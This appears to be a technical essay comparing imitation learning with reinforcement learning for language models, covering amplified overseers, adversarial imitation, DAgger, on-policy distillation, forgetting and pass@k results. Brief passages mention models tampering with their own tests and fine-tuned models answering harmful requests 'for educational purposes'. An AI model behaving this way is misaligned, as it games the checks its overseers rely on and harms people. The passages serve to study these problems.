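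Dai replied to Christiano that an overseer could adjust its teaching, as an adult does for a child. It could raise the difficulty gradually, step back when the learner stopped improving, and then try another way of doing the task. In the block example, the person would slow down. Dai later wrote that he had received no answer on this point.

Researchers have since tried several versions of this idea. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a student to copy simpler teachers first and stronger ones as it improves. Another approach is to rewrite a strong teacher's solutions. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a separate model to rewrite mathematical solutions by DeepSeek's R1, which often include lines of reasoning that R1 tries and abandons. The reward was higher when the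 new wording was predictable to the student and when the rewritten reasoning led the student towards the same answer as the original. A version that still contained an abandoned step received no reward.

The students then learned by plain imitation. The table gives the results for a seven-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Average on mathematics | Average on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 70.0% |
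| R1's original solutions | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| R1's solutions, some of them rewritten | 54.2% | 71.1% |

Copying the original solutions improved the student's mathematics but damaged its other abilities, and rewriting them prevented the damage. Replacing the flawed solutions with cleaner ones from R1 gave only 52.7% and 57.6%, so the rewriting did more than remove bad examples. Students with one and three billion parameters gained about as much in mathematics but less on other questions.

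The teacher can also adapt to the student, though it may lose its own skill. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first moved the probabilities of a three-billion-parameter teacher directly towards those of a half-billion-parameter student. On questions about dates, this initially raised the accuracy of the teacher's students from 30.2% to 38.5%. With further training, the teacher began to copy the student's mistakes. Its own accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its students' accuracy dropped to 29.0%.

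Lei and colleagues then trained the teacher by RL. They rewarded correct answers and reasoning to which the student assigned high probability, and penalised padding. The teacher kept its accuracy, and the student's average over four reasoning tests rose from 39.2% with the original teacher to 45.5% with the adapted one. The gain on competition mathematics was less than one percentage point.

These experiments support Dai's suggestion that better teaching can narrow the gap. But both groups used RL to find the better teaching, so they only moved RL from the student to the teacher. An amplified overseer could try to get the same benefit by search. It could write several explanations, check that each is correct, and use a copy of the learner to estimate how likely the learner would have been to write each one.

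Simplification can fail, because some tasks may have no solution that the learner can reproduce. It also can't help the learner use a method that the overseer never thinks to demonstrate.

### Better measures of closeness

Another reply is that the block example relies on a poor measure of closeness. KL divergence treats slow stacking and throwing the blocks across the room as equally bad, since the person does neither. A commenter suggested the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It requires a defined distance between every pair of outcomes.

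Suppose quick and slow stacking are 1 unit apart, and failure is 10 units from both. A robot that always fails is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units from the person. One that always stacks slowly is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 units away. The closest robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, at a distance of 0.95. It still copies the person's 5% failure rate, but it is far better than a robot that always fails.

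The distances are easy to choose for blocks, but the commenter suspected there might be no good measure for written answers. Someone who can say which mistakes in an essay matter, and by how much, can do most of what RL requires of a judge.

We can also compare only some features of the behaviour, though again someone has to decide which ones to ignore. If the comparison ignores speed and considers only whether the blocks end up stacked, a slow robot that stacks them 95% of the time matches the person perfectly, and the KL divergence between them is zero in either order.

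### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposed that the demonstrator and the learner should each try to imitate the other. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system that is learning, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the judge. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as well as he can while still always completing the task.

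With blocks, the game might go as follows.

1. Hugh stacks quickly. Arthur sometimes fails and sometimes stacks slowly.
2. Eva learns that quick stacking means Hugh, and that anything else means Arthur.
3. Hugh slows down, because he still has to stack the blocks and wants to look like Arthur.
4. Failing now gives Arthur away, while slow stacking doesn't. Arthur learns to stack slowly.

The learner, Arthur, is trained only to be mistaken for the overseer, Hugh, and is not scored on how well he stacks blocks. Hugh decides what counts as doing the task. Christiano hoped this training would be less likely to lead to carefully engineered disasters than training for results in the world.

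Arthur can learn from the game only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to cross a room through the game, even though both can cross it. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh needs to understand which behavior lets Eva identify him. Christiano suggests that Eva could explain her guesses or that Hugh could learn by trial and error, with help from AI assistants.

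Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* traces the proposal to earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a classifier tries to distinguish human from machine performance and the machine learns to fool it. In Christiano's version, the human adapts too. He argues that this matters because AI systems can imitate people perfectly in very few areas. If the machine can do a task only by methods the human can't copy, the human needs help from other AI systems, as in iterated amplification.

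### RL from demonstrations

Training a learner to fool a judge is often called adversarial imitation. It uses RL, but the information about what is good comes from demonstrations. If the demonstrator gives answer y with probability d(y) and the learner gives it with probability p(y), an ideal judge that sees equal numbers of answers from each puts the probability that y came from the demonstrator at

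D(y) = d(y)/(d(y) + p(y))

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation (2026)* explains that the judge's score, in logarithmic form, is the log of d(y)/p(y). The score therefore changes whenever the learner does, which can make training unstable. The paper's method keeps some of the learner's older answers among the judge's comparisons to reduce this instability.

The formula also shows why Hugh's adjustment matters. If the person keeps stacking quickly and the robot always fails, D is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, for a failure and 0 for a slow success, so an ideal judge would still teach the robot to fail. Real judges are neural networks, which may partly reward a result that resembles a good demonstration, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

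Training a model against a judge can work better than plain copying. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student to write answers that a judge couldn't tell from those of GPT-5-Chat, a much stronger OpenAI model. They used only the teacher's written answers. The student became comparable to its teacher in an automatic evaluation on chat questions, and the method consistently beat copying the teacher's answers. A similar score on chat questions doesn't mean that the student acquired all of the teacher's abilities.

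*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning, using demonstrations that contained expert answers without the reasoning behind them. One language model served as both learner and critic. The learner reasoned and then answered. The critic compared the learner's answer with an expert's and either guessed which was the expert's or declared a tie. The critic earned a reward for guessing correctly, the learner earned one when the critic guessed wrong, and both earned a smaller reward for a tie.

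They tested the method on mathematics problems, poetry and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the other two had seven billion each. GPT-5 judged the model's poems against the experts' poems.

| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
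| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RL from demonstrations | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RL with the learned critic came close to RL with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes simple arithmetic. It fell further behind on mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. Part of its lead over imitation came from reasoning before answering, which the expert answers didn't include. Cai and colleagues also had the original model write reasoning for the expert answers, then trained it to imitate both. The resulting model scored 48.6% on mathematics but only 12.5% on Countdown.

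The method also needed several measures to keep it stable. On mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the option of a tie, and to 35.4% when the critic no longer trained on older answers.

### Adding a verifier

If a verifier is available, a judge of demonstrations can assess what the verifier misses. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called VARL, which multiplies the verifier's score by the judge's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores 0 overall however human it looks.

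VARL raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at fixing faulty programs from 50% to 65%. RL with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs, whereas VARL made small changes like those of human programmers. RL with only the judge also produced small changes but didn't improve accuracy, since the judge had learned what human corrections look like, not whether they work. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the critic did improve accuracy, but it reasoned about each answer and had an expert's answer to compare it with.

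Damani and colleagues also tried VARL on stories, using a language model's preferences instead of a verifier. It raised the share of stories preferred to human-written ones from 2% to 22%. RL on the preferences alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories.

When the judge compared complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Damani and colleagues got better results by having it compare short descriptions of plot, style and tone. They also used VARL to discourage a model from tampering with its own tests.

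In the block example, VARL would give a failure zero because the verifier rejects it. An ideal judge that saw the robot's speed would also give a slow success zero, so the robot would have nothing to learn from. If the judge saw only the finished stack, it couldn't tell a slow success from a quick one, and the robot would earn about half a point for each stack it completed.

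## How much of RL's benefit comes from training on the learner's own attempts?

RL differs from ordinary imitation in two ways. The learner receives scores instead of examples, and the scores apply to answers that it wrote itself. Researchers call training data on-policy when it consists of the learner's own current attempts. An experiment that compares RL with imitation of stored demonstrations changes both the type of feedback and the source of the answers, so it can't show which change matters. The table separates the two changes.

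| | Demonstrator's answers | Learner's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher supplies or grades each step | Ordinary imitation | DAgger, on-policy distillation |
| Judge scores the whole answer | Imitation weighted by scores | RL |

If the methods in the top right do as well as RL, an overseer can get the benefit of on-policy data without a reward. A teacher or judge still has to respond to the learner's attempts, because unscored samples add nothing on average, as Swamy and colleagues proved.

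### How copying errors build up

A learner that copies a good driver sees only the situations a good driver gets into. If it drifts towards the kerb, it has no example of how to steer back. Language models have a similar problem, because each word they write becomes part of the text they continue. If the solutions they learn from contain no arithmetic slips, they never see how to notice and correct one.

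Suppose the learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the learner never recovers, it loses the step with its first mistake and every step after it, about 37 steps on average. If it recovers immediately, it loses one step on average. With a small error rate ε and a task of H steps, the average loss is about εH²/2 without recovery and εH with it. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the loss for a learner that never recovers.

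The standard remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Stéphane Ross and colleagues:

1. The learner attempts the task.
2. The expert looks at the situations the learner got into and says what to do in each one.
3. The learner trains by imitation on these answers together with the earlier ones, and then tries again.

The expert gives no scores. The learner still copies, but it now has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

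*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the classical guarantees for both methods. For behavior cloning, the loss in total score is at most proportional to R × H × ε, where R is the range of possible total scores, H is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the learner's error in imitating the expert. When every step can earn a point, R equals H, so the bound grows with the square of the task's length. DAgger's bound replaces R with μ, which measures how much a single wrong action can lower the score if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover with little loss, μ stays small and the bound grows in proportion to H. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, μ can be as large as H and DAgger loses its advantage.

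### When longer tasks carry no penalty

The 63% figure assumes that the error rate per step stays at 1% as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues show that this assumption can be too pessimistic, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. They consider the chance that a run departs from the expert's behaviour at any point.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert pass through the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement can lead to a loss of at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement, and errors don't compound further.

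Imitation with the negative log-likelihood loss fits the probabilities of whole demonstrations. If the developer chooses among N possible learners and has n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ)/n

The run length H doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,000 possible learners, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. Real networks have far more than 1,000 possible settings, but the paper extends the argument to infinite classes of learners.

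The result holds only if one of the possible learners matches the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise a longer task gives it more to learn. The table shows how the bound for plain copying grows with H when the expert is consistent.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
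| Total score has a fixed range | No growth | H |
| Every step can earn a point | H | H² |

In the left-hand column, querying the expert during training can't improve the guarantee in general. DAgger can still help with particular sets of learners, and it has a provable advantage in the right-hand column. If the expert's behaviour varies at random, the guarantee weakens for both methods, because the loss may fall only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

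In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners trained to copy an expert did no worse on longer tasks. Results on small language-generation tasks were similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues still expect questioning the expert to help in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out. One is that the learner may be unable to represent the expert, which is Christiano's worry about amplification. The theorem is therefore more reassuring when the learner can already copy the expert than when the overseer is far more capable than the learner.

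### A teacher that grades every word

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes it as imitation with an expert who is available during training. The student model writes an answer, and at each word the teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next word, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

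The students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about three billion. All the students had already learned the tasks by imitation. Averaged over the student sizes, the improvement from on-policy distillation was 2.1 times that from standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

A simpler version scores only the words the student chose. If the student gives a word probability p and the teacher gives it probability q, the word's score is log(q/p). When the student gives a word probability 0.5, the word scores −3.9 if the teacher gives it 0.01 and +0.5 if the teacher gives it 0.8. This version uses RL methods, but the feedback comes entirely from the teacher's probabilities, with no check on whether the answer is right.

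*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the words that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer at the end, because it follows predictably from what the student has already written. RL that scores the final answer would give every word of the attempt the same low score.

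Qwen's developers compared RL with on-policy distillation on a student model with eight billion parameters. Both started after a stage of ordinary imitation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours for the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines got a similar result. Imitating solutions to 400,000 problems brought a student of the same size to 60%, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 more problems raised it to 70%. By extrapolation, imitation alone would have needed about two million problems to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The multiple is 9 if the demonstrations already exist, and 30 if the computation used to write them is counted.

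Neither comparison includes the computation used to train the teacher. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a copy of the model from before that training. On-policy distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. But RL had already found the strategy that the copy learned. The researchers suggest that most of RL's computation goes into searching for strategies, not into updating the model.

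On-policy distillation also has a version of RL's exploration problem. A method that grades only the words the student writes can't reinforce a useful word that the student never writes, so the student is usually trained by imitation first. Agarwal and colleagues' version partly avoids the problem because the teacher gives probabilities for every possible next word, but it gives them only in contexts that the student's own writing leads to.

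### Using the same model as teacher

The teacher can be the same model as the student rather than a larger one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes this method, called on-policy self-distillation. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is also given extra information, typically a correct solution, and computes its own probabilities for each word of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to do without the extra information.

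The extra information can be feedback such as error messages from a failed program, as in SDPO, a related method. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also lists the model's own earlier attempts, instructions to be concise, and solutions chosen by majority vote among the model's answers. Majority voting needs no outside source of correct answers.

A teacher of this kind can give poor advice. *VASPO* (2026) cites studies that found difficulties with models trained to reason at length, with information specific to one problem, and with unreliable advice after some of the ways a student begins an attempt. Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the extra information works mainly as a switch for the model's thinking.

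Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, find another limit, which is that the teacher's advantage shrinks as the student learns the obvious corrections. They therefore train the teacher as well, alternating between two steps. First, the teacher learns to use written feedback to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Then the student makes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the improved teacher assigns to them.

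This method beat both ordinary RL and earlier self-distillation on scientific reasoning and programming. But RL with a right-or-wrong score eventually did best on difficult mathematics, and with base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Self-distillation tends to collapse in these cases, and the new method delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The method also still relied on rewards, because it trained the teacher on attempts marked as successes and failures.

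### Does RL generalise better?

Several studies report that RL teaches models rules that carry over to new situations, while imitation leads them to memorize the training examples. In the best known, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for imitation in language-model research.) The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

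They also trained the model to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, such as "north", and the test used relative ones, such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
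| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are percentages of correct steps. RL improved every result, though only by a few points on cards, and further imitation worsened every result. But the model needed an initial stage of imitation before RL so that it would answer in a usable format. During RL, the model could also revise an answer after reading a verifier's message, and it generalised better when allowed more revisions. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own attempts.

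Later studies attribute imitation's failure to generalise to the demonstrations. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), much of the failure comes from repeating the same instructions in every training example. If every example says that a king counts as 10, the model can learn to produce the right answers without using the instruction. Varying the instructions let imitation generalise to new ones, and adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped it with harder problems. With both changes, imitation matched or beat the RL baselines. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the data, and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap.

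In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning and correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, although the training data covered neither subject.

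The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. Training on poorer mathematics solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Weaker base models also gained less, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning more than its methods. Even in the successful runs, the trained models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

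Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute imitation's weak generalisation to its loss function, which gives the least likely words the most influence. They weighted each word's loss by the probability the learner gave that word at that point in training, as Ng and Dodgson did in their disk-cleaning experiment. With this change, imitation generalised better in mathematics, programming and tasks with images, even though the learner still trained on fixed demonstrations rather than its own attempts.

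### Does RL forget less?

The evidence for on-policy data is stronger on forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter model, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and then tested them on unrelated tasks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their earlier ability than the supervised models did. A seven-billion-parameter model that controlled a simulated robot showed the same pattern.

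To find the cause, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained the model on its own attempts (on-policy) and two on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method used both right and wrong answers and the other used only right ones. The model forgot little with either on-policy method and more with the other two. One on-policy method sampled answers from the current model and trained it to imitate the correct ones. So the model could keep its old skills without learning from its failures, though a judge still had to pick out the correct answers.

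Their explanation is that the learner's own attempts lead it to a solution close to the base model. In the three-answer example from the first section, the learner gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose B and C are now equally correct. If the learner imitates its own correct attempts, it ends up giving B with probability 0.83 and C with probability 0.17. Its KL divergence from the base model is then ln(1/0.30), or 1.2, the smallest possible for a learner that is always correct. If it instead imitates a demonstrator who always gives C, the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0.

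In the experiments, the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task predicted how much the model would forget, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, imitation caused less forgetting than RL. Imitating the outputs of an RL-trained model did as well as RL. Both results show that imitation can limit forgetting if the demonstrations are close to what the learner already does.

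Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to eight billion parameters. They also found that removing the penalty for moving away from the base model usually didn't increase forgetting, which ruled it out as the main reason RL causes less forgetting. Imitating correct answers from the initial model still led to more forgetting than RL, but imitation caused much less forgetting when they collected new answers from the learner at the start of each pass through the data. The answers therefore don't have to be completely up to date, and collecting them once per pass takes less compute than collecting new attempts at every step.

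A low learning rate also reduced forgetting during imitation learning, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more training.

Stored samples stop being on-policy as the learner changes. Thinking Machines trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate its own unfiltered answers, which on average should have changed nothing, but the model became worse at following instructions. The likely reason is that each batch of samples differs slightly from the model's probabilities, so training on it shifts the model, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of the model.

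On-policy distillation doesn't drift in this way, because the teacher stays fixed. In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a mix of 70% internal company documents and 30% general conversation. They then used the original model as the teacher to restore the trained model's ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
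|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on the mixture | 36% | 79% |
| After on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model recovered most of the lost ability and kept its new knowledge, and no one scored any of its answers.

### A case where the score mattered

Imitation can go badly wrong when the demonstrations are one-sided, as Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues show in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026). They taught a four-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, which they made by removing one condition from a true theorem. A program checked each proposed counterexample. The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise true theorems, which have no counterexample.

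The model first learned by imitating 1,000 counterexamples, then trained further with RL using two kinds of score. One gave credit only for a counterexample that made the statement's conclusion false, and the other gave partial credit for meeting some of the statement's conditions. The figures below for the trained models are averages over four runs.

| Training | Recognised true theorems |
|---|---|
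| None | 0.27 |
| Imitation | 0.00 |
| Imitation, then RL with partial credit | 0.33 |
| Imitation, then RL without partial credit | 0.66 |

The untrained model's 0.27 understates its ability, because it ran out of space before answering on most of the theorems. But when the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the imitation-trained model called 70% of the true theorems false. Every demonstration contained a counterexample, so the model had learned that every statement has one.

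RL also trained the model only on false statements, never on true theorems. Without partial credit, a wrong counterexample and a refusal to give one both scored zero, so the reward gave no incentive to guess when the model was uncertain. With partial credit, even a bad guess usually scored higher than a refusal, and the model kept guessing. The two versions of RL found counterexamples about equally well, at 0.49 with partial credit and 0.46 without.

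Both versions also trained on the model's own attempts, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.66 came from the design of the score, not from on-policy data alone. The experiment doesn't show that imitation was bound to fail, because Zouak and colleagues deliberately left true theorems out of the demonstrations. They acknowledge that including some would have removed the problem they wanted to study. An overseer who answered "this one is true" when appropriate would not have taught the model that every statement is false.

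### Questioning an amplified overseer

An amplified overseer can respond to the learner's own attempts as well as write demonstrations. For instance, if the learner writes half a proof with a mistake in the third line, the overseer could show how to go back, correct the line and carry on, and the learner would then imitate that continuation. This is DAgger with an amplified overseer as the expert, and it needs no reward. The overseer could also discover gaps in its demonstrations, for example by seeing the learner invent counterexamples to true theorems.

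The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. An ordinary teacher model can give probabilities for every word of an answer in a single pass, but a person with many helpers has no such probabilities. If the overseer makes 100 calls to the learner each time it decides how to continue, commenting on every word of a 300-word answer takes 30,000 calls, while commenting at ten points takes 1,000.

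Self-distillation could make grading more efficient. The overseer could use its 100 calls to produce one careful solution or critique and show it to a copy of the learner, which could then grade all 300 words in one pass. How well this works would depend on whether the copy can use the critique. Li and colleagues tried to correct the teacher's weakness at this by training it.

Asking the overseer what it would do next also has a limit that asking more often doesn't remove. Suppose the overseer can safely walk a narrow cliff path of ten steps, but the learner slips on 5% of steps. A learner that copies the overseer's choice at every step survives about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A long detour away from the cliff would be safer, but the overseer has no reason to take it because it never slips. RL would favour the detour if the learner tried it often enough, because the scores are based on what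 happens when the learner itself acts.

An amplified overseer could also find the detour, but only if it asks what a learner that slips this often should do, rather than what the overseer would do itself. It can estimate how often the learner slips by watching copies of the learner walk, and then demonstrate the detour for the learner to imitate.

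## Does RL teach language models anything they could not already do?

RL can raise a model's average score by teaching it to solve problems it could never solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. The difference matters to an overseer who can write out good answers. If RL only makes occasional successes more frequent, the overseer could instead collect those successes and train the model to imitate them. This wouldn't work if RL finds answers that neither the model nor the overseer would have produced, because there would be no examples to imitate.

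Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 1%, this is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. To get a less noisy estimate, researchers usually draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. They then calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

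Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RL-trained models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

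In one run, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 competition problems for 450 steps, making about 460,000 attempts, and was then tested on 821 other problems.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. After the first 150 steps, the RL model was still slightly ahead at 256 attempts on an easier set of problems.

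A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, an RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, and five of six AIME problems that they could judge clearly, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

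The gain in pass@1 is valuable in practice, because one correct answer in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. But an overseer with a verifier can find that answer and use it as a demonstration. On this evidence, imitation could achieve much of what RL adds.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate R1's written solutions. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve, while RL narrowed it. But the model was imitating a much stronger one, as in DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

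### How far can a rare answer rise?

The penalty that developers often add for moving away from the base model explains part of this pattern. The first section stated which probabilities are best under that penalty, and the proof is short. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the score. Training tries to maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

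Now define a third set of probabilities,

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes them sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of q from q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q*. The optimal trained model is therefore q*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

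In the three-answer example, A, B and C start at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and score 0, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 11 and 55, and the new probabilities are 0.11, 0.45 and 0.44. C has the best score and the largest multiplier, but its starting probability was so low that it ends up only about as likely as B.

A rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in score, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the common answer's original probability divided by the rare one's. C starts one-fifth as likely as B and scores 0.4 more, so it overtakes B when β falls below about 0.249. Li and Liu point out that a small change in β or in the scores can therefore make a new behaviour seem to appear suddenly. If C had started at one in a million, β would have to fall to about 0.03, and the learner would need about a million attempts, on average, to produce C once.

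The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the run in the table above didn't use one. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL's search is confined to texts like those the base model usually produces. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, and most texts unlike the base model's usual output are nonsense and score zero. RL then rewards the successes that the base model already tends to produce. In their experiments, taking 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still scored higher.

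Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the answers it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Nearly every text has some tiny probability under a language model, so asking whether an answer is possible at all would not help. They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | Before training, the base model | Training has to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already gives the good answer regularly | Make it more consistent |
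| Tail reweighting | Gives it rarely, though many samples will include one | Find the successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Change how the model searches, with tools, step-by-step checks or feedback |
| Unsupported | Cannot produce it | Supply new information or a better base model |

Whether an answer is in the tail of the model's distribution or out of reach depends on how many attempts the developer can sample. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 100 times in a million, but probably not at all in a hundred.

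In the first two regimes, an overseer can write the answers or choose them from the learner's samples, so imitation can teach the same answers as RL. In the third, an amplified overseer can use its helpers to work out the answer, for instance by checking each step as it appears, as in the earlier ten-step problem, and then write it down for the learner to copy. In the fourth, RL has no successes to reinforce. A demonstration can still supply the missing information, but only if the overseer has it.

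### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yue and colleagues mostly studied base models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied 20 released RL models whose starting models had already been trained to do so. Eighteen had up to 7 billion parameters, and the other two had 14 and 32 billion. Yang gave each RL model and its starting model eight length-limited attempts at each physics and mathematics problem, and split the change in pass@1 into three parts.

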